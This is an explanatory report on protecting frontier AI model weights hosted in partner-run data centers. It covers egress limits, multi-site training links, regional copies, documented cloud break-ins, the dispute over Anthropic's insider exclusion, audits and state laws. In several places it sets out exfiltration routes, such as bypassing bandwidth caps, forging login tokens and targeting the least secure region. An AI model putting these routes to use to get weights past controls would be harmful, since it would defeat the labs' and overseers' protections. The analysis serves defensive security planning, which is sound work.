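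A limit that the operator's staff can't change in software would protect the lab better. For example, the lab could install its own device in a locked cage and route every outgoing fiber through it. If the device's hardware could not exceed the chosen speed, a dishonest operator would have to open the cage or lay another cable to send data out faster, and an inspector might find either.

The limit also has to cover less obvious exits. Lambda's design includes an emergency internet connection for the management network. If such a connection ran at 100 megabits per second with no limit, it could carry out 1 terabyte in 22 hours. The lab and the operator could each count the data leaving through every exit and compare totals, so that neither company's staff could hide a large transfer alone. These are inferences about what would work, and it is not public whether any lab has such an arrangement.

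### Training across several sites

Clusters spread over several data centers, such as Project Rainier and Microsoft's Fairwater sites, need very fast connections to train one model together. Microsoft calls its network for this the AI WAN.

In a common method, each site uses its own share of the training data to calculate how the weights should change. The sites then average their results and take the next step together. At two bytes per parameter, one such update is as large as the 2 terabytes of weights. If each site sends its full update within a ten-second step, the connection has to carry 1.6 terabits per second. Compression and better scheduling can reduce this, but the rate in this example is 160,000 times a limit of 10 megabits per second.

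No useful egress limit can apply to a connection like that. Encryption protects the data from someone who taps the line, but a thief who has broken into one site could use the line to send the weights to the other site, if the other site's defenses are weaker.

The updates are themselves sensitive, because all the updates from a training run add up to the difference between the starting weights and the finished ones. Someone who recorded and decrypted every update, and knew the starting weights, could in principle rebuild the model without opening a checkpoint.

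Thiergart and colleagues avoid these problems by keeping each weight enclave in one facility and sending large transfers on encrypted drives. But one of their main open questions is whether long-distance lines can be made secure against a state, even with several tested encryption devices in a row. A state might know of flaws in the devices, or record the encrypted traffic and wait until it can break the encryption. Government agencies and their contractors can use devices certified by the US National Security Agency, which meet a higher standard than the draft requires. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs may prefer these if the government cooperates.

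If better analysis showed that the lines were safe, a later version of the draft could allow direct links between enclaves. The links would still bypass the egress limit, so the lab would have to protect all the connected sites as one enclave. If the lines were not safe, labs would have to train each protected model at a single site or find a method that works with drives.

#### Training with less communication

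Researchers are developing methods in which each site trains alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. If the sites in the example exchanged updates every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, the average speed they need would fall from 1.6 terabits to 3.2 gigabits per second. Distant sites would be much cheaper to connect, but the required speed would still be 320 times the limit of 10 megabits per second. At that limit, a single exchange would take 19 days.

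Drives can move the data more easily. One 2-terabyte delivery a day carries as much as a line running at 185 megabits per second. The difficulty is the delay, because with ten-second steps each site would take 8,640 steps between deliveries, and the sites' versions of the model could drift so far apart that combining them would work poorly. The most useful research for security would therefore show how long sites can work separately without harming the model. Smaller updates would help less, since a drive has room for large ones.

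Thiergart and colleagues suggest a daily exchange by drive for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Reinforcement learning is a reasonable candidate because the model can spend much of its time on the attempts, when the sites do not need to exchange updates. But a drive carried by courier bypasses every limit on the network, so the lab would have to guard the drives, send the keys separately and account for every copy.

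### Copies for customers

Even a lab that trains a model at one site usually sends copies elsewhere once the model is finished. Anthropic's February 2026 inventory lists Claude Opus 4.6 on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and Anthropic's own service. A separate version of Claude for national security work runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. The inventory does not give the weights' locations, but these services almost certainly require copies at several companies. Each company may also run the model at data centers in several parts of the world.

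Every new region needs a full copy of the weights. Sending 1 terabyte at 10 megabits per second would delay a launch there by nine days, so a lab will probably want a faster route that is exempt from the bandwidth limit. A thief would try to use that route.

The lab could restrict the fast route to encrypted weights and release the key only after remote attestation, as in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. But an egress limit would not stop a thief from taking the key out, and the thief could then target the encrypted copy in whichever region had the weakest security. Using a different key for each region would reduce this risk.

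Spreading the work across regions makes a strict limit more practical. If 20 regions shared the million tokens a second equally, each would need only 1.6 megabits per second for its answers, and stealing 1 terabyte from one region would take 58 days instead of three. A thief who broke into all 20 could take a different twentieth from each and still finish in three days, but would have to avoid detection in every region.

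The regions are unlikely to be equally secure. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report warns that the company is becoming easier to attack as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies. A thief needs only one complete copy of the weights and could choose the region with the highest limit or the weakest monitoring.

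## What do past break-ins at cloud providers show?

The best-documented break-ins at cloud companies involved a stolen login key, a weakly protected test account and outdated servers. Reserving machines for one lab removes none of these weaknesses. The lab may still log in through the provider's identity service, exchange email with the provider's staff and rely on them for repairs.

Most cloud intrusions start on the customer's side. In the second half of 2025, attackers most often got in through third-party software that customers had not patched, according to Google data reported in Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* (2026). Break-ins at the provider are less common, but a single one can expose many customers.

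### A stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and in 503 related personal accounts. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government. The review links the group to China and to a 2009 attack on Google and dozens of other companies.

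Storm-0558 had one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with such a key. Other services admit anyone whose token has a valid signature, so whoever holds the key can make tokens in other people's names.

Several mistakes made this key unusually powerful. Microsoft created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021, but staff replaced these keys by hand and stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. A separate flaw led Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service for businesses, to accept tokens signed with the consumer key. Storm-0558 could then open essentially any mailbox on the service.

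The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department's security team was the first to notice, when it saw unusual activity on June 15. The next day, an alert written by the department's own staff went off, based on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. By early July, Microsoft had canceled the key, fixed the flaw, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring.

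The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. By the time the Board finished in March 2024, Microsoft had investigated 46 possible explanations for the loss of the key but still did not know how or when it was lost. The same group may have taken the key during an earlier intrusion. Between April and August 2021, the group was inside Microsoft's corporate network, using the account of an engineer who had joined through an acquisition. It looked for documents about identity systems and Azure management. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence.

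### Would a forged token have opened a lab's storage?

Dedicated servers would not have blocked a forged login token. In OpenAI's 2024 design, researchers log in through Microsoft's Entra ID before they open unreleased weights. An attacker who forged a token for a researcher with existing permission could bypass the approvals in AccessManager, because they would already have been granted. The attacker would still have to reach OpenAI's private network and get the weights out, even though the network only allows data to be sent to a list of permitted destinations.

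That is an inference from OpenAI's design, and it is unclear whether this key would have worked there. Microsoft found that the group had used the key only on Exchange Online. Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded from its own limited review that the key could sign tokens for many other types of application.

Amazon's and Oracle's clusters may be less exposed to this kind of theft. AWS told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it signs each request with a key that can authorize only that action. Oracle said that each customer of its main cloud has its own pair of keys. If so, a thief who stole one customer's key could not use it to impersonate all the others. These are the companies' own descriptions, but the Board says that at least one major provider already uses each of the protections it recommends, so cloud providers can avoid Microsoft's mistakes.

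A lab could also have trouble finding out what had happened. Microsoft at first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken its data on June 21, but later logs put the first access on June 6. Commerce could not check for itself, because it had no premium license at the time and Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for it. A lab on a rented cluster could depend just as much on the operator for records of the layers it doesn't control. The Board wants providers to log all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and to keep those logs for at least six months at no extra charge.

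### Russian spies in Microsoft's email

The next major intrusion began in late November 2023, when a group that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into an old Microsoft test account. The group used a password spray, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. The account's permissions let the group read some corporate email, including messages of senior executives and security staff. Microsoft itself detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. In its announcement a week later, Microsoft (2024) promised to apply its current security standards to its older systems, even if this disrupted its business.

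At that point Microsoft had no evidence that the hackers had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had used what they stole to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft still had no evidence of a break-in to the systems it hosts for customers. It neither repeated nor withdrew its earlier statement about AI systems.

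This attack would expose a dedicated cluster indirectly. Some of the stolen emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. CSIAC's *ED 24-02*, a US emergency directive on the incident, warns that the hackers were using such login details to get into customers' systems or try to. A lab can avoid this risk by never emailing a password or key to its provider. It has less control over the provider's design documents, lists of administrators and source code, all of which would help a spy plan an attack on the cluster. It is not public whether OpenAI was among the customers Microsoft warned.

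### Oracle's old servers

In the spring of 2025, someone using the name "rose87168" was selling 6 million records taken from Oracle login systems, including encrypted passwords and key files. The Record reports that several security firms confirmed the sale and that the records concerned more than 140,000 customers. The seller asked other hackers for help decrypting the passwords and offered to remove customers' data for a fee.

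Oracle denied that the hacker had broken into Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its main cloud. It told customers the incident was limited to the affected servers, according to ITPro's *CISA issues warning in wake of Oracle cloud credentials leak*. MSSP Alert's *CISA Flags Risks from Legacy Oracle Cloud Credential Leak* describes these servers as outdated. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) said in April that the scope of the incident was unconfirmed. It is unclear how long the hacker had access, whether Oracle noticed before the sale and what it changed afterwards.

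If Oracle is right, the incident did not affect the cloud service that now runs OpenAI's work in Abilene, where Oracle began delivering racks only in June 2025. Some risk could remain. CISA warned that people reuse passwords on unrelated systems and write them into scripts and automation tools, where they are hard to find. Operators of large clusters depend on such scripts to set up thousands of machines, so one old password in a script could let an intruder into a cluster that had no connection to the original servers.

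### Engineers in China and their American escorts

A foreign intelligence service may not need to break in if it can recruit or pressure the provider's support staff. In 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain sensitive cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department required anyone handling the data in these systems to be a US citizen or permanent resident, so the engineers described each job and sent the commands to security-cleared "digital escorts" in the United States, who pasted them into the government's system.

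The escorts often could not judge what they were pasting. A later ProPublica account describes a job advertisement that offered $18 to $28 an hour and treated most technical skills as "nice to have". One escort said that they and their colleagues trusted the commands but could not tell whether the commands were malicious. Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data, and experts told ProPublica that a citizen would find it difficult to refuse a direct request from the security services.

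Microsoft responded that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' systems or data, that it trained the escorts, and that it had told the government about the arrangement. A former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the arrangement said that audit logs and other safeguards kept the risk minimal. But ProPublica found no mention of foreign engineers in a security plan that Microsoft had given the department.

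There is no public evidence that any of the engineers did harm. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon opened an investigation in August 2025 and ordered an outside audit. The Pentagon has since declined to say whether the investigation found anything.

Microsoft stopped using teams in China for the Defense Department's cloud that July, according to a company statement quoted by Windows Central. In September, the department banned its cloud suppliers from using staff based in China. It also required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they oversee, and suppliers to log the commands that escorts run at the direction of foreign engineers, ProPublica reports. A ban on access from China and other adversarial countries later became law.

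These rules protect the Pentagon but not AI labs. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts in its wider government cloud. AWS and Google declined to comment on whether they use escorts, and Oracle did not respond. The countries where support staff for OpenAI's clusters work are not public. OpenAI could restrict those locations by contract, and Amazon's Nitro system should prevent support staff from logging in to Amazon's servers at all.

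The case also matters for the SL5 Standard, which relies on escorts to supervise vendors in the most secure areas. An escort with a clean background check may still watch a technician install a malicious part and think it is a routine repair. Requiring escorts to understand the work, as the Pentagon does, would help but would make suitable escorts harder to find.

### Flaws and break-ins reported in 2026

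In July 2026, Wiz disclosed a flaw in Azure CosmosDB, a Microsoft database service, that would have let a hacker remotely compromise any of its users. Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and found no evidence that it had affected customers. Wiz's owner, Alphabet, also owns Google Cloud, which competes with Microsoft, but outside researchers agreed that the flaw was serious.

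A lab probably wouldn't store terabytes of weights in such a database, but it might keep records there that would help an intruder. In 2025, the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that would have been more dangerous for a cluster. It could have let hackers take over Microsoft cloud accounts on a mass scale, and OpenAI uses accounts to decide who may open the weights. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too.

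Another report that summer was weaker evidence against Microsoft. A hacker offered more than 3.6 million employee records from the Microsoft cloud environments of nine large companies, but said the break-ins used stolen credentials. Nobody had confirmed a flaw in Azure or Entra ID itself, according to @IT's *Azure/Entraから情報を抜かせない 大企業9社・364万件流出事案で見えた防御の穴* (2026).

The most serious break-in of the year may not have been a provider's fault either. Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported in November that hackers had entered Cloud One, the system the Air Force uses to manage much of its computing. It runs on the clouds of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to a source cited in Engadget's *Hackers reportedly infiltrated the Air Force's cloud systems*, the hackers used a vulnerability to reach the control plane, the software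 that manages the rest of the system. The Air Force found the breach during an upgrade. It is unclear who the hackers were, how long they had access and what they took, and there is no public sign that any of the four providers failed.

OpenAI faces a similar risk because it also now uses several clouds and needs its own software to manage access across them. An intruder who took over that software might reach weights at every provider, however well each one protected its own layer. Cleaning up could also be difficult. After the Cloud One breach, some users lost their administrator rights and the Air Force blocked updates to running applications, so staff could not apply various fixes.

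### What the large providers do well

Microsoft's response to the 2023 break-in was much better than its prevention. After the State Department called, Microsoft identified the other victims, most of whom nobody else could have found, and obtained the malware that the hackers used to forge tokens. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Microsoft's help was critical to understanding the attack. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board that had severely criticized Microsoft, credits the company in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant work to improve its security.

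In response to the 2009 attack, Google rebuilt its identity system so that, wherever possible, it records every login token it issues and can recognize a forgery. It also automated the replacement of signing keys where it could and added stronger hardware-based login protection. Microsoft and Amazon design security chips for their own servers. Few labs have comparable hardware or security teams that have followed the same state hackers for years, and a lab that ran its own sites would have to build or buy both.

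### Has anyone stolen a frontier model from a partner's cluster?

No company or government has publicly confirmed that hackers took a frontier model's weights from a partner-run cluster in any of these cases. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a provider may not know about a theft. Microsoft did not have the logs to show when it lost its signing key, and if the 2021 theory is right, the hackers had the key for about two years before anyone noticed. A theft of weights could be even harder to notice, because the original file stays where it was and a state could run its copy in secret.

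A provider that knows about a break-in may disclose little about it or explain it incorrectly. The Board found that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws that customers don't have to fix themselves. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation of how it lost its key. It soon realized that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024. RAND's experts warned that many attacks by states also stay secret.

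The lack of reported thefts is not evidence of a hidden one either, because there would also be no reports if the defenses had worked or if nobody had seriously tried. Providers do sometimes disclose embarrassing intrusions quickly, as Microsoft did within a week of detecting the Russian group.

A lack of public signs of theft is somewhat better evidence against theft by criminals than by spies, because criminals often need to find a buyer. The person who had Oracle's records, for example, advertised them. The espionage group Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox on Exchange Online but chose only a few hundred, and Microsoft believes it did so partly to avoid getting caught.

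## What have the labs promised about partners' data centers, and who can check?

The theft of a model may leave no public trace, so outsiders must judge a partner's data center largely by what the lab has promised about it. Anthropic has made the most specific promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules for handling dangerous models. In November 2025, a critic and two Anthropic employees publicly disagreed about whether those promises covered the companies that host Anthropic's models.

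### The accusation and the replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made his case there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that weights can be at most as secure as the company that hosts them, and reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would too. Ordinary data centers at all three companies therefore probably held the weights.
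3. A senior executive at any of them could order the company's own spies to take the weights. The spies would have almost unlimited physical access and could alter the entry logs.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running server.

Habryka therefore thought Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. He also suspected, with less confidence, that Microsoft's weaker security would let in some outside attackers.

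The last step is plausible but unproven. Habryka relied partly on the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic about running models on untrusted machines, and took its recommendations as a sign that most data centers did not yet follow them. The TEE.fail attack, published the month before, supports his claim. But nobody has published a similar attack on Amazon's Trainium servers, and Anthropic may have negotiated extra safeguards. Another participant in the discussion pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, and Habryka answered that keeping staff from logging in leaves open what someone could do by opening the server.

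Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, replied that a change Anthropic made that May had put Habryka's scenario outside the policy's scope.

The two replies are compatible because Clinton described where the protections apply, while Karnofsky described whom they are meant to stop. Anthropic could apply every ASL-3 control in an Amazon data center without claiming that the controls would stop Amazon's own executives. Habryka asked Clinton whether he was claiming that they would. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May change addressed the concern.

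### What the policy promised

In version 2.2 of the RSP, then in force, Anthropic promised to make models at this level "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It divided the attackers into two groups:

- **In scope:** hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods.
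- **Out of scope:** state programs that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days.

A footnote to that promise limited "internal employees" to insiders who have no access to systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic added this exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced its first model with ASL-3 protections, and called the change a minor revision. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

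### Does an Amazon executive count as an insider?

Karnofsky's reading fits the footnote's definition, which depends on a person's access, not their employer. A technician who can request an hour with a server running Claude literally meets the definition, and an executive who can authorize that visit probably does too. Karnofsky added that a definition of insider threats from the US cybersecurity agency CISA seemed to support his reading.

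The surrounding text supports Habryka's reading of "insiders" as people who work at Anthropic. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also explains the change by referring to a "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", and does not mention anyone at a cloud company. A commenter searched RAND's report on securing weights, which the policy cites as guidance, and found that it almost always discusses insiders as employees. One passage gives employees only as an example, so the term could include other people.

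The two men also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that it covered 2,000 to 3,000 people under Karnofsky's reading, while Habryka and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders.

Habryka counted people who could get to the machines, while Karnofsky later explained that he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights. Even after asking around, Karnofsky was unsure why the footnote referred to systems. Either definition is a problem for his defense. If the exclusion covers everyone with access to the machines, it covers the executive but also a large workforce that Anthropic did not hire. If it covers only people authorized to access the weights, the workforce is small, but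 an executive without that authorization is no longer excluded. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorization would find the weights hard to steal, though he was not confident.

Anthropic's exclusion of about ten powerful non-state groups might have been a better defense. Habryka rejected it because the attack would not need zero-days and because more than ten organizations probably have comparable skills. But the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, whatever method it uses in a particular attack. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have enormous resources and employ people to find zero-days, so they could plausibly be three of the ten. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky appears to have made this argument.

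The promise to stop "most" attackers also leaves some room for failure. Habryka's reading of "insider" is the more natural one, but he did not establish a violation, which would require showing that no other exclusion applied and that the hosts could extract the weights. Clinton's assurance does not settle whether they could, because he gave no details that outsiders could check.

### Would an executive give the order?

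Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6 percent chance that one of them would consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year. Karnofsky doubted that the companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve a theft unless AI became far more capable.

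In a related exchange on Twitter, a critic argued that the theft would be a felony and would permanently damage the company that committed it. Habryka compared it to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which executives went ahead with despite the danger. He imagined that 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and that a theft made having it 10 percentage points more likely, with less than a 10 percent chance of getting caught. The expected gain would be about 3 percent of the company's value, so on those numbers the theft would be profitable unless exposure cost Microsoft more than about 30 percent of its value. The calculation leaves out the loss of other customers and the risk of prison, which executives can't pass on to shareholders.

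A low probability still leaves Habryka's main complaint unresolved. Anthropic had explicitly listed corporate espionage teams, and the companies with the most use for a rival's weights are other AI developers, including some of Anthropic's own hosts.

### What replaced the disputed wording

Habryka suggested three ways to fix the policy. In order of preference, Anthropic could explicitly exclude major computing providers, use a word other than "insider", or at least define the word. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

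Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, dropped the list of attackers and the footnote. In version 3.4, effective July 8, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, though the measures may change. Anthropic designed those protections with the same exclusion for insiders, so the old problem remains.

The rewrite separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The strictest recommendations are for AI that can automate AI research:

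- Developers should have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, aimed at the strongest plausible attackers that no credible industry-wide safety regime binds.
- Companies under such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights.
- Even "malicious employees and other insiders" with the highest access should not be able to use it to cause a catastrophe.

Until such a regime exists, Amazon and Google could count as threats under these recommendations, which is closer to Habryka's position than to Karnofsky's. But Anthropic still doesn't define "other insiders". It mentions contractors and the company's own chief executive, but it is unclear whether a cloud provider's technician counts as a contractor.

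The consequences of falling short have changed too. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it met the standard. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, traces a similar commitment to pause back to the first version. Now, if Anthropic departs from the protections it has described, it must track and report noteworthy changes, generally in its next risk report. It promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, although it says it may also pause at other times.

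### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, compares twelve companies' policies and lists the security of model weights among their common elements. The policies differ in how clearly they identify the attackers.

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI ties security to how dangerous a model is. The controls include layered defenses, strict limits on access and regular audits by outside firms. OpenAI does not specify which attackers it covers and which it excludes, as Anthropic did. This avoids the argument over insiders but leaves it unclear whether the controls are supposed to stop an administrator at Microsoft or Oracle. The stricter rules OpenAI announced for its Astra model in August 2026 do not settle this either. Microsoft's case is more complicated because it has a license to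 use many of the same weights.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. The framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it.

A lab could meet SL2 at a partner's site without protecting its weights from the operator's staff, because RAND considers insiders only from SL3 upwards. This issue arises less often for Google because it runs most of its own data centers, but it does arise when Google installs Gemini on servers in customers' buildings, where the customer controls physical access.

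Anthropic is the only one of the three labs with an explicit, easy-to-find rule for partners' sites. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to document how its models would meet the security standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. Those documents are not public.

### What an auditor would see

Anthropic requires some checks by contract. It says on its transparency page that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must maintain a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications. Anthropic does not say there whether it may inspect the vendors' data centers itself. It is also unclear whether OpenAI may audit CoreWeave, because the detailed security terms of their contract are not public.

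The best-known certifications and audits are ISO 27001 and SOC 2. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company manages its security systematically. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the company's controls, and for the more demanding type it also tests whether they worked over several months. In both cases, the provider hires the auditor and decides which services and sites to include. A SOC 2 report can also leave out a subcontractor's controls. If Lambda rented a hall from Hut 8, a report on Lambda might exclude Hut 8's guards, and Anthropic would need a separate report on Hut 8.

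These audits are also poorly suited to catching Habryka's scenario. An auditor might pick 25 visits from a door log and confirm that a manager approved each one. A visit ordered by an executive would have the right approval and pass the test. To catch it, the auditor would need evidence the operator's managers could not alter, such as footage from the lab's own camera or data from a sealed device that records every time someone opens a rack.

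Anthropic also holds a certificate for ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. The certificate shows that an outside body has examined how Anthropic governs its AI, but it provides little information about the servers in a partner's data center.

### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP called for plans to audit the security program. The company expected the audits to include independent checks of its threat models, tests of whether a sample of controls worked, and simulated attacks by well-known experts. It would share the findings with its management but did not promise to publish them.

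Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for more public review. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The firm does not assess results, so Anthropic could pass by publishing its risk reports on time, even if a partner's site was insecure.

Other reviewers comment on the risk reports themselves. Anthropic has to arrange such a review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information an outsider would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees help choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings.

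Anthropic's reviewers would probably be better at judging the models than the data centers. Anthropic requires them to have experience in testing AI for dangerous abilities and behavior, but not in physical or hardware security. The policy lets them read the report but doesn't give them the right to enter a partner's building. Anthropic may leave information out of the public version because of contracts with third parties. Reviewers see much more, but Anthropic can still withhold information from them when necessary to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It is unclear whether a cloud company's confidentiality clause would be enough reason to do so.

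Anthropic's own staff do some of the checking. The officer in charge of the policy reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, to see whether they are consistent with it. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. An engineer who knew that a partner had refused a required control could therefore report it, but no one at Anthropic can report a hidden device that only the partner's staff know about.

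### Whom the laws reach

The RSP is voluntary, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires Anthropic and other large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the RSP, covers how it protects model weights.

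SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it secures "unreleased" weights against unauthorized transfer by internal or external parties. The most natural reading of "unreleased" includes models that customers can use but not download. The requirement covers transfer by an Amazon technician, whether or not the technician counts as an insider. But the law lets the developer decide how strong the protection is, so a weak framework could comply.

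The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks. If Anthropic falsely claimed that Amazon's sites had certain protections, the state could act against Anthropic under this law, but not against Amazon merely for hosting the weights.

SB 53 might not reveal a theft either. Developers must report unauthorized access to weights if it results in death or injury, so a spy who copied a model and used it quietly might not trigger a report. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* notes that developers must also disclose whether third parties took part in testing a new model, but testing a model is different from testing the data center where it runs.

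| Law | What the developer must do | Does it reach the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of weights | Not as a host |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Not as a host |
| EU AI Act | Protect the most capable models and their physical infrastructure | Not as a host |

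The EU's wording is the most useful for a rented cluster because Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its "physical infrastructure", with no exception for infrastructure that someone else owns. A lab would have to get that protection through its contracts. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, gives more detail on securing weights and includes independent security reviews.

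Some operators also have to follow these laws as developers. METR's comparison includes policies from Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and G42, which is Stargate UAE's landlord. But a company's duties as a developer concern its own models, so Amazon's policy does not have to explain how Amazon protects Claude. METR's comparison does not include Oracle, CoreWeave, Lambda or Crusoe.

A more general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, does place direct duties on operators in the EU. Cloud and data center companies must manage security risks, including those from their suppliers, and national authorities can inspect the most important of these companies on site. An inspector could therefore examine a European data center that serves Claude without relying on Anthropic's contract. But NIS2 has no specific rules for model weights, and it gives European inspectors no right to enter the clusters in Indiana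 and Texas.

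## Is a lab safer running its own data centers?

A lab that ran its own data centers could decide who enters the building and who updates the firmware, instead of negotiating both with an operator. The lab would probably be safer from a host that develops rival models, but it might not be safer from a foreign intelligence service, at least at first. The largest cloud companies have spent years building defenses that a lab or a young operator would have to create. Anthropic's new sites are only a partial test of this approach, since other companies own the buildings and chips and will probably run most of the sites.

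### What Anthropic controls at its new sites

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a company that builds and runs AI clusters (Anthropic, 2025). It was the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through a cloud company, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). Liberal.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Fluidstack was little known in the United States at the time, and that it moved its headquarters from Britain to New York because the deal was so important to it. Anthropic expected sites to open throughout 2026, but it is unclear how many have opened.

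The best-documented site is River Bend in Louisiana. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), relaying a November Financial Times report, says that about 1,300 people work there around the clock. Hut 8 is developing the site, which should open in 2027 and supply Anthropic with about 245 megawatts. Lockwood explains that Fluidstack leases the finished space from developers like Hut 8, and Anthropic runs its work on Fluidstack's infrastructure. He believes, but is not certain, that Fluidstack also installs and operates the accelerators, networks and storage.

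The chips have a different owner. Big Sky, an investment company led by Apollo and backed by the chip designer Broadcom, agreed to buy about 875,000 of Google's TPUs for River Bend and three other sites. Anthropic will lease the chips for about $7.2 billion a year and can buy them after five years for $95.

Under Anthropic's wider program, Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the land and power and operate the data centers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarizes Fortune's reporting on Anthropic's investor prospectus. An earlier report from June, *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*, described leases under which Anthropic would operate the sites itself. The plan may have changed, or it may differ between sites. Anthropic has hired people with data center experience, including a manager who spent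 six years building data centers at Google, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure*.

Anthropic leases far more than it buys. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The investors Macquarie and GIC will fund and own another group of American sites and rent them to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). GIC manages Singapore's foreign reserves, so Anthropic will have a landlord with ties to a foreign government, as OpenAI does in Abu Dhabi. However, GIC's role is mainly financial and gives it no obvious reason to enter a data hall.

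### What the other labs own

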